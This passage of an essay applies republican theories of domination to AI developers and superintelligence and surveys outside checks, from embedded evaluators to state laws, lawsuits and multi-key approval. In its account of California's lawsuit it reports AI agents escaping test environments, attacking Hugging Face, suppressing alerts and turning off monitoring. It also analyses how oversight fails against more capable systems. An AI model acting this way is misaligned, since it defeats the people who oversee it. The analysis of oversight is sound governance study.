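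Republicans have to explain to the extra 20,000 victims why they were better protected against domination than people whom nobody harmed. Their best answer relies on Pettit's distinction between objecting to a power and worrying about how likely its holder is to use it. Republicans can admit that the checked developer is more dangerous this year and still object to the unchecked developer's power. But the distinction doesn't settle how much each concern should count. A reporter might reasonably choose the unchecked developer for herself while voting for a law to check it.

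Republicans also seem to need probability to decide when a check is good enough. A stranger can always stab someone in the street, so Pettit and Skinner have said that only stabbing with impunity must be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether this condition holds if 70% of stabbings lead to prosecution, and notes that some people would still get stabbed even if every stabbing did. Republicans can reply that they care about a different probability, the chance that interference would succeed if the power-holder wanted it. That chance is 100% for the unchecked developer and 10% for the checked one, and it does not change when the managers become nicer.

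*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that domination affects the quality of people's freedom, not its quantity. On this view, the unchecked developer's users could have more freedom, but it would be worth less to them.

### A gentle giant

Kramer's most direct objection to Pettit concerns a man who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him but is a shy recluse with no inclination to do so. His neighbours do not adjust their behaviour to please him. Kramer thinks it distorts the situation to say that he has severely curtailed their freedom just by being strong. The man's strength need not be physical, since he might have talents or ancestors that would attract many loyal followers if he let them join him.

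Pettit can fairly easily answer the version with followers, because a man who has yet to gather any may be able to acquire power without having it yet. A gentle giant who is already strong enough is a harder case. People can't usually change their characters at will, so his gentleness might seem to be a check.

Suppose violence horrifies the giant so much that he would freeze if he tried to hit anyone. Then his size gives him no power to hit his neighbours. But most gentle people could hit someone and just don't want to. If the giant is like them, only his will protects his neighbours, and they would lose that protection if his will changed, even slowly. They can't do much to keep him gentle, and they would have nobody to appeal to if he developed a grievance against one of them.

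Pettit thinks people must themselves control the powers they are exposed to, so on his view a stable character is not a check. The question is harder for Lovett, who thinks effective, publicly known rules are enough, because a person's character can also be reliable and well known. He could answer that a rule binds whoever holds a position, whereas one person's good character does not bind their successor. This difference is important for companies, which keep their power when a scrupulous chief executive retires.

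According to the encyclopedia entry, Ingham and Lovett say people may ignore the possibility that a power-holder will turn hostile if it would make no practical difference for everyone to learn that he is not hostile. In a society that expects husbands to control their wives, news that one husband is benevolent might lead an employer to offer his wife a job, so the possibility still matters. In San Francisco the same news would change nothing, so people may ignore it. By this test, the possibility that a developer will turn hostile matters if businesses would rely on the developer more once they learned that its managers were trustworthy.

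Jafarov and Huseynli object that motives people can safely ignore are simply motives that are unlikely enough, which brings back the probability view. They also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house. She is dying and depressed and does not want to go out. Everyone knows this, so nobody would behave differently on learning that he would never stop her. He therefore passes the test, although he still has the power to stop her. This example is awkward for republicans because they agree with Berlin that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like prison.

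### A machine that would never turn on us

The largest imaginable giant is a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of such machines: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since asked how to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if those researchers succeeded. The argument runs roughly as follows:

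1. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
2. So if it were friendly, only its own wishes would keep it from harming people.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and only its own wishes restrain it.
4. People whom another agent dominates are unfree, however well it treats them.
5. So people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

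Sparrow takes the first premise from writers who warn about superintelligence, and admits finding it hard to judge whether such machines are coming. The argument would fail if people could keep a reliable off switch, though whoever held the switch might then dominate everyone else.

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would not be answerable to people even if it asked them what they wanted and carried out their decisions, as a civil service does. A government must do more than listen to reasons. It is answerable to its citizens because they can overthrow it if its reasons don't convince them, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that stopped listening.

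A machine guaranteed never to want to harm people is a harder case. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks the machine would still be a master, because it could harm people if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to.

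Even a machine that could never want to harm people could still harm them if, contrary to its design, it did want to. It therefore fails the same test as the machine with stable good wishes. Sparrow needs some other reason to compare reliably benevolent machines with human masters, and some of the usual reasons no longer apply. A kind master may wake up in a bad temper, and he may be kinder to slaves who please him, so they learn to please him. Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI as cats and dogs pander to their owners, but they would have no reason to if its benevolence did not depend on how they behaved.

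If the machine's goals could never change, people might still have a complaint against its designers, who would have decided how everyone else must live. Sparrow also warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own. A well-meaning machine that valued safety above all else might ban mountaineering forever. Designers could avoid this by letting the machine revise its view of what is good for people, but then people would depend on its judgement again.

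Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Developers cannot reliably control even today's systems, as they learned when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. In practice, people would rely on a guarantee that might be false. Carter and Kramer could share that worry, because it is about the chance that the machine will do harm.

### Is the real wrong inferiority?

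Kolodny agrees with republicans that having a master is objectionable, but disagrees about why. As Pettit reports his view, each person has a claim not to rank below anyone else in a social hierarchy. One person can rank below another because the other has power over her, has more power than she does over third parties, or gets more respect from people for no good reason. An executive who has no power over a reporter's account may still rank above her if ministers always return his calls but never hers.

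Inequalities of this kind matter less if they are brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the two people otherwise deal with each other as equals. Kolodny calls these tempering factors, and they are missing in caste and slavery, his extreme examples of inferiority. Since ease of escape is one of them, he has a reason to care whether users can easily move to another developer.

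On this view, only natural persons can be superiors. Kolodny thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. A company therefore cannot be anyone's superior, but the people who run it can be. He says the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and the same is true of an AI developer. A superintelligence is not a natural person either, so it could not make anyone inferior to itself. Kolodny accepts that living under such an alien power may be objectionable, but that would be a separate complaint.

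Having power over someone is not enough to make her inferior. The more powerful person must also use or welcome the power, or the weaker one must submit to it, for example by fearing it or feeling grateful that he does not use it. Pettit infers that good conduct can remove the wrong. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks her inferiority would end if Torvald meant her only good, and perhaps even regretted his power, but that Torvald would still dominate her until the law changed. Nora could also end her inferiority by becoming indifferent or defiant, so she might be partly to blame if she stayed submissive. Pettit finds this surprising, and it does seem harsh to tell her that.

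But Pettit's inference is too quick. By his own summary of Kolodny, using the power, welcoming it and submitting to it are each enough for inferiority. Both Torvald and Nora would therefore have to change to end the wrong. His goodwill would not be enough if she felt grateful for it, and her defiance would not be enough if he enjoyed his power. Kind masters are the most likely to inspire gratitude, so Kolodny can often explain what is wrong with depending on them. But his view, unlike Pettit's, still implies that the right attitudes on both sides could end the wrong without any change in the law.

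Pettit doesn't claim that inferiority is harmless. Slavery and caste are wrong in so many ways that defenders of either ideal can cite them as examples. But he rejects Kolodny's suggestion that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" mainly concern rank. A slave surely minds more that his master can hurt him than that he ranks below his master. Kolodny's ideal is better suited to cases like the drivers who never stop for Black hitchhikers, where the insult is clear but it is hard to identify anyone who has power over the hitchhikers.

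### What should a well-meaning executive do?

Kolodny describes five conditions under which officials could hold power over citizens without being their superiors:

- Impersonal reasons justify the difference in power.
- Officials use their power only to serve such reasons.
- Their decisions apply to themselves as well.
- Citizens have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions.
- Officials answer to citizens for how they use their power.

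Kolodny meant these conditions for governments, but a developer's chief executive could choose to meet many of them. She could publish the grounds for closing an account, apply them to her own friends, consult users on equal terms and answer their complaints in public. Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny wants institutions to force officials to meet the conditions or thinks it is enough if officials choose to. If choosing is enough, an executive could stop being her users' superior without giving up any power.

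Republicans would call all this self-restraint, because she or her successor could reverse it. To stop the company from dominating its users, she would have to give up some of its power, for instance by letting an independent tribunal restore accounts under an arrangement the company could not cancel. Whether a developer's written commitments give up power in this way depends on who can change them.

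Kolodny's ideal is more demanding in other respects. Even if the tribunal worked perfectly, the executive might still have far more influence over society, and receive far more deference, than her users. Republicans would object to this inequality only if it gave her or her company unchecked power over someone's basic liberties.

### What is it worth to avoid relying on goodwill?

Checks take time and money, and the people who operate them make mistakes. Sparrow thinks the benefits of a superintelligence would have to be "spectacular" to justify giving up our freedom for them, but accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should. He also suspects that the companies building AI have encouraged people to dwell on its benefits. Even if they have, the benefits could still be large. If a check delayed a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, many people would reasonably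 prefer to rely on the developer's goodwill for a while.

This argument justifies only as much unchecked power as the benefit requires. A developer can look for a cure without being free to read reporters' messages. Society also doesn't usually have to choose between goodwill and checks. If the scrupulous developer in the toy example accepted the other's check, the chance of interference would fall to 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, making it safer than either developer was originally. A developer that means well should therefore have little objection to a check that places little burden on it.

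A more serious objection is that a careful developer might fall behind a reckless one while it waited for approval. Binding only the careful developer could then leave everyone worse off, which is a good reason to bind its rivals too. Emergencies are a different problem, because a developer may have minutes to shut down an AI agent that is attacking a hospital. A check can let the developer act without permission as long as it has to answer for it afterwards, just as firefighters can break down a door without first asking a judge.

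Societies already accept some harm to avoid relying on goodwill. Many require police officers to get a warrant before they search a home, including officers who have never abused their powers, and some criminals escape as a result. Simpson may be right that everyone has to rely to some extent on other people's good character, but that does not show that they should rely on it more than they have to.

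How much it is reasonable to give up to avoid relying on another's goodwill depends partly on whether people could later change their minds. A village that depends on a kind landowner for water during one dry summer can dig its own well before the next. People who put themselves under a superintelligence that nobody could overrule would be making the choice for their descendants too, and no one could ever correct a mistake about its goodwill.

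## What checks could bind an AI developer?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its AI systems become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it did not need anyone else's permission to do so.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for dropping its pledge to pause, since a careful developer that stops while its rivals carry on could leave everyone worse off. But such a pledge matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to drop it. Anthropic could release itself because the pledge was only self-restraint. A check would have required the company to persuade a court, a regulator or another outside body to release it.

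Other constraints on developers range from boards of trustees to European fines. The value of each depends on whether the developer can remove it, whether the people affected can trigger it, whether those enforcing it can see what the developer is doing and act in time, and whether they gain unchecked power themselves.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These rules have some value even though the company can change them. Suppose a developer's rules say that its system will not favour the developer in news summaries. A reporter who notices that the summaries leave out lawsuits against the developer can show that it has broken its word, and some customers may leave, but she can't make the company include the lawsuits.

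A safety policy also leaves the company to judge its own conduct. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The AI blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also seems to have been crossed.

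ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and can change the consequences of crossing it.

### Who can dismiss the board?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body power over the company's directors. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

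Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board may be a check on a chief executive, who cannot dismiss the people who choose the company's board. They do less to bind the company as a whole. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, nearly all the same people sat on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards when the new structure began, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

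Even a clear legal power may be useless if using it would wreck the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then ran the charity that controlled the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him soon left. The staff's threat to quit was a stronger check than the board's legal power, but in this case it protected Altman from the people who were supposed to supervise him.

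Outsiders also cannot easily get these bodies to act. A reporter who loses her account, for example, has no right to a hearing before Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have some authority over the foundation because it is a charity, but she would have to persuade one of them to take an interest.

### Evaluators with a desk in the office

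In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested particular models or reviewed documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as working inside the company, where they observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff.

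Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems, starting with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how models are built. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

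OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

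Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

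Publishing what employees say is also difficult. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a failed safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The engineer may also decide it's safer to keep quiet, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, apparently for sharing information improperly during an earlier collaboration with outsiders. All three researchers think the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

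OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, which may well happen. thezvi is glad that the work is going ahead at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. But because the access is voluntary, OpenAI could promise one kind in September and grant another in November. METR had asked to examine OpenAI's internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave it a narrower task.

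### What can an evaluator change?

Evaluators with good access to a company can discover things that other outsiders cannot. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation that had started before the embedding programme. According to thezvi's summary, AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The evidence included Anthropic's unreleased models, and someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

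But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but the redaction means that the public has to trust METR's judgement and other experts cannot find its mistakes.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The regulator they work for can also order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR, which evaluates Anthropic, can warn people but must rely on others to act.

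Advice can still have an effect when others are ready to act on it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) gives an example from the European Union. If national parliaments holding a third of the allotted votes object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries, the European Commission must review the proposal but can decide to keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it, saying that the proposal lacked support among governments. An evaluator's report may work in the same way, by giving customers, investors or legislators a reason to use powers that the evaluator lacks.

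### Who chooses the evaluators?

Capture occurs when an overseer starts to serve the interests of those it is supposed to oversee. Even without a bribe, an evaluator may soften its report because it wants to be invited back, or because its staff hope to work for the developer one day. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the influence of job prospects. They don't address the evaluator's wish to be invited back, because, as Reuters points out, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

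METR has removed one source of influence by refusing payment for this work. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator needs a developer's permission more than its money, because it can report little about models it cannot access.

So far METR has not behaved like a captured evaluator. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly said that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few participants and badly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is good evidence that the company can tolerate criticism, though a finding that delayed a major release or the company's stock market debut would be a harder test.

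Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. The consulting firm Accenture, which helps businesses and governments use AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, an open letter with more than 100 signatories set out AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A firm whose business is helping clients adopt AI may find that condition hard to meet. Goodfire raises a similar question. thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks its new role looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

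The letter also asks developers to admit several evaluators and let them disagree in public, which makes it harder to capture them all. A law could go further by taxing every developer to pay for evaluations and having a public body assign the evaluators. Developers could then not choose lenient evaluators or dismiss strict ones. But the industry might capture the public body too, partly because that body would need the industry's knowledge. Bennett and Claassen observe that firms help set global standards in fields where writing the rules requires their expertise.

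### What the law adds

On 29 September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but no penalty. The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. OpenAI said its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but according to thezvi it did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

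State laws are harder to escape. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, but employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting serious dangers.

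This law turns part of a developer's self-restraint into a check, because the state can penalise the developer for ignoring its own published framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and it can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version with its reasons, as long as the new version meets the law's requirements.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which let an auditor examine the evidence without anyone having to complain first. How well audits work depends on who picks and pays the auditor, as it does with embedded evaluators. Congress could override all these state laws with a single federal one, so developers can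 lobby it to remove checks they cannot remove themselves.

The European Union has stronger powers than California. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of these models, inspect the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

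A company that builds products on a model can complain to the European Commission about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which limits the Commission's power over them. But an ordinary user cannot make the Commission act.

These laws also do little about many of the powers a developer could use to dominate people. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer could close the account of every reporter who criticised it without meeting that threshold. The European definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights, but it concerns large-scale effects, so a single reporter whose account was closed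 would still need some other law.

### California against OpenAI

Older laws may fill some of the gaps. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of deceiving people about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or disturbs the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

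The suit also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, says the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 known incidents Bonta counts were one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They would total $2.5 billion if the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

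A court is a good check in several ways. OpenAI cannot dismiss the judge, and Bonta has to prove his case before he can interfere with the company. Californians who have lost money to an unfair business practice can also sue under the same law, though they cannot collect the civil penalties. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI replied that he seems to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If prosecutors could choose their targets freely, developers might learn to please them, so it matters that courts apply the same standard when other companies' systems escape.

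### Licences, fair terms and public computers

Most of these constraints take effect late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey which found that AI rules concentrate on the deployment, operation and monitoring of systems, by which time the developer has already made the important design choices. Licensing would take effect earlier, because a developer would need a public authority's permission before training or releasing a system above some level of capability, and would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

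A licence would be a much stronger check than a report, but it would give the licensing authority a great deal of power. An authority free to refuse any application could treat developers as the ministry treated the shopkeepers who kept quiet to save their licences. The authority would need published criteria, deadlines and a court that could overrule it, and any emergency powers would need an expiry date. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but that modern emergency powers have tended to outlast the emergency. Licensing could also protect existing developers from competition if small newcomers could not afford the paperwork.

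A duty to supply on fair terms would help the reporter more. Electricity companies generally cannot cut off a household because they dislike its politics, and a similar rule could stop developers from closing accounts without a good reason. A user could take her complaint to a tribunal, which could restore her account while it heard the case. Under this rule, when OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor, it would have had to prove that SpaceX was likely to break its terms, and the programmers could have given evidence about what they stood to lose.

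Such a duty would need exceptions. Developers must be able to act at once against a user who is planning a cyberattack, and it would be unfair to make them help a rival copy their models. The case for the duty is strongest where users have no good alternative. If users can switch developers in an afternoon, the tribunal may not be worth having.

Public compute would give an AI developer's users more alternatives. A government could pay for large computers on which universities, hospitals and small companies could run open models or train their own. Users would then lose less if a developer refused to serve them, although public compute would not restrict what the developer could do. The officials who shared out the computing time would have some power over its users, so they too would need rules and an appeals process.

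Finally, a law could reserve seats on a developer's board for its workers and users. Their representatives would see the company's plans and could object before it acted. But OpenAI's staff did not side with the board in 2023, and workers who own shares may care more about the company's value than about its users' liberties. Users would be hard to represent because there are so many of them and they want different things.

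| Constraint | Can the developer lift it? | Can those affected set it in motion? | Can the checker see and act in time? | Does the checker gain unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and rules for models | Yes | No | The company sees most, but may not want to act | There is no outside checker |
| Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's foundation | The chief executive cannot; Anthropic's shareholders could | No | They can replace directors, if staff and investors accept it | Some, over the company |
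| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by narrowing or ending access | Staff can talk to them, within limits | They see early but can only report | No |
| White House accord | Yes | No | Nobody can enforce it | No |
| California's AI law | No, but it can rewrite its own framework | Only employees who suffer retaliation | Reports come quickly, penalties later | Little, because courts decide |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Reports come quickly, penalties later | Little, because courts decide |
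| Illinois's audits | No, but it may influence an auditor it picks | Audits need no complaint | Depends on the auditor's access | Little |
| EU powers | No | Companies that build on the model can complain | Yes, if the Commission has enough experts | Some, subject to the courts |
| Lawsuits | No | Sometimes | Usually only after the harm | Little |
| Licensing | No | Only if the law lets them object | Yes, before training or release | A lot, without clear criteria and appeals |
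| Duty to supply on fair terms | No | Yes | Yes, if the tribunal is quick | Some, subject to appeal |
| Public compute | No | They can apply to use it | It reduces reliance on developers instead | Some, over who may use it |
| Seats for workers and users | No, if the law requires them | Through their representatives | They see early but others can outvote them | Little |

No single constraint does well on every question. Evaluators learn a great deal about a developer but cannot act on it. Courts can act, but they learn little until something has gone wrong. Combining the two would remove many of these weaknesses. For example, a law could give evaluators a right of entry and require a regulator to respond to what they find.

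### What if the overseer cannot keep up?

All these checks assume that somebody can tell when a developer or its system has done wrong. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Citizens can notice that inflation is too high without being as clever as a central banker, but they may be unable to judge a system whose reasoning no human can follow.

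Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited official role, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People have the legal right to suspend or replace it, but they might not know when to use that right, and the system might be able to stop them from using it. The legal right does not constrain the system if the people who hold it can neither understand the system nor override it in practice.

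He adds that the usual safeguards would start to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. Against a superintelligence, each of these safeguards depends on the overseers' ability to judge what it has done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three checks each miss a serious violation 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the overseers cannot understand what they are looking at, in which case all three checks miss the violation, the chance that nobody catches it is 10% + (90% × 0.8%), or about 10.7%. Adding more checks of the same kind can never bring it below 10%.

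Rost considers the objection that his conclusion follows trivially from judging a superhuman system by standards only humans could meet. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet these standards, and that the failures differ in kind. Better institutions might stop the system's role from growing, or prevent everything from depending on one machine. But he thinks republicans need new theory to say what it would mean for people to control something permanently far more capable than themselves.

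Today's developers are a less extreme case. An inspector may be able to find out from a company's emails whether it closed a reporter's account because she criticised it, without needing to understand how its model works. Where inspectors seem unable to understand a system, they often also lack access to it. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which a Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a program's predictions of whether offenders would reoffend. Nobody could examine the program properly because its maker claimed it was a trade secret, though it was simple enough for people to understand. A law can remove that kind of secrecy, at least for evaluators.

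Overseers can also require the developer to prove that its system is safe. METR did not have to know everything about Anthropic's models to see that a small survey was poor evidence of their safety. Similarly, a licensing authority could refuse a licence if it could not follow the developer's argument. Refusal protects people from a system that nobody understands, but it may also deny them a cure for a disease, and an authority under pressure to approve the cure may start accepting arguments it cannot follow.

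Another reply is to use AI to supervise AI. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger systems, and suggests that several systems with different aims might check one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly propose checks and balances among people, states, companies and advanced AI systems. This approach can bind a developer only if the developer cannot retrain the system that supervises it. The systems must also differ enough not to share blind spots, or the 10% in the toy calculation will remain.

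According to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint, OpenAI has reported that AI agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. It later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If a developer's own monitors can fail this way, an evaluator who relies on the monitors' records may see nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore need to run their own tests on the developer's newest internal models as well as its released ones.

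## What checks could bind a government that uses such AI?

Suppose again that a president orders the arrest of every opposition candidate a week before an election. This time AI systems find the addresses, prepare the warrants and drive the vehicles that collect the candidates, so no civil servant can delay the paperwork and no police officer can warn a newspaper.

Officials could obstruct such an order because they learned of it before it took effect, had to help carry it out, and kept their scruples even if the president objected. Any replacement for them must also learn of the order in time, be able to stop it, and be hard for the president to remove. Courts and elections still matter, but a court that learns of the arrests only after the vote cannot stop them from affecting it.

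### Machines that refuse

One proposal, which researchers call law-following AI, is to train the government's AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious officer would. For example, a system would check for a valid warrant before making an arrest. If it were unsure whether an order was legal, it would refer the order to a judge or legal officer. Its developers would have to decide in advance whether it should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict. Nobody had decided this in Forethought's story of the robots that surrounded a parliament.

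Such a system would also refuse some lawful orders by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military system receives a million orders a year, of which ten are seriously unlawful. It refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones. That makes about ten correct refusals and 1,000 mistaken ones, so a commander who meets a refusal can reasonably assume it is an error. Commanders will want an override, but if they can use it alone, it will also let through the ten unlawful orders. They could instead appeal to a lawyer outside the chain of command, though in combat even a few minutes' delay could get people killed. Enemies might also learn to provoke refusals, for example by making a weapons store look like a hospital.

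Law-following AI would do little about oppression by lawful means, such as a police chief fining only journalists for rolling through stop signs. Developers could train a system to judge the purpose of an order as well as its legality, but then their idea of a proper purpose would limit an elected government. A short, published list of forbidden acts would give developers less power. 80,000 Hours recommends principles of this kind for military AI, including one against attacking civilians. It also recommends inspections to find out whether a system is secretly loyal to someone.

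Whoever can retrain or replace the system can remove its refusals. Developers can also make "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction, and 80,000 Hours wants them to restrict access to these. If the president can have such a model installed just by asking, training the AI to follow the law will hardly delay him. Law-following AI is a check only if changing the system requires the consent of people the president does not control.

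### Who has to agree, and who finds out?

A system could also require several officials to approve its most dangerous uses, such as force against people inside the country, bulk surveillance, or changes to its own rules. Each official would hold a digital key, and the system would not act until enough of them had used theirs.

The number of keys required involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five officials, each of whom answers within ten minutes 90% of the time and would wrongly approve an unlawful order 20% of the time. If they act independently, the results are:

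| Rule | Chance that enough officials answer in time to approve a lawful order | Chance that they approve an unlawful order, if all five answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 59% | 0.03% |
| Any three of the five must approve | 99% | 5.8% |

Who the officials are matters more than how many there are. If the president can dismiss them, he can keep replacing them until enough of them agree with him. This would be much harder if a court chose one, the legislature another and the opposition a third. The technicians who maintain the system could also bypass the keys, so any change to the software should need the same approvals. Foreign spies could try to blackmail the officials, though under the second rule they would need three of them.

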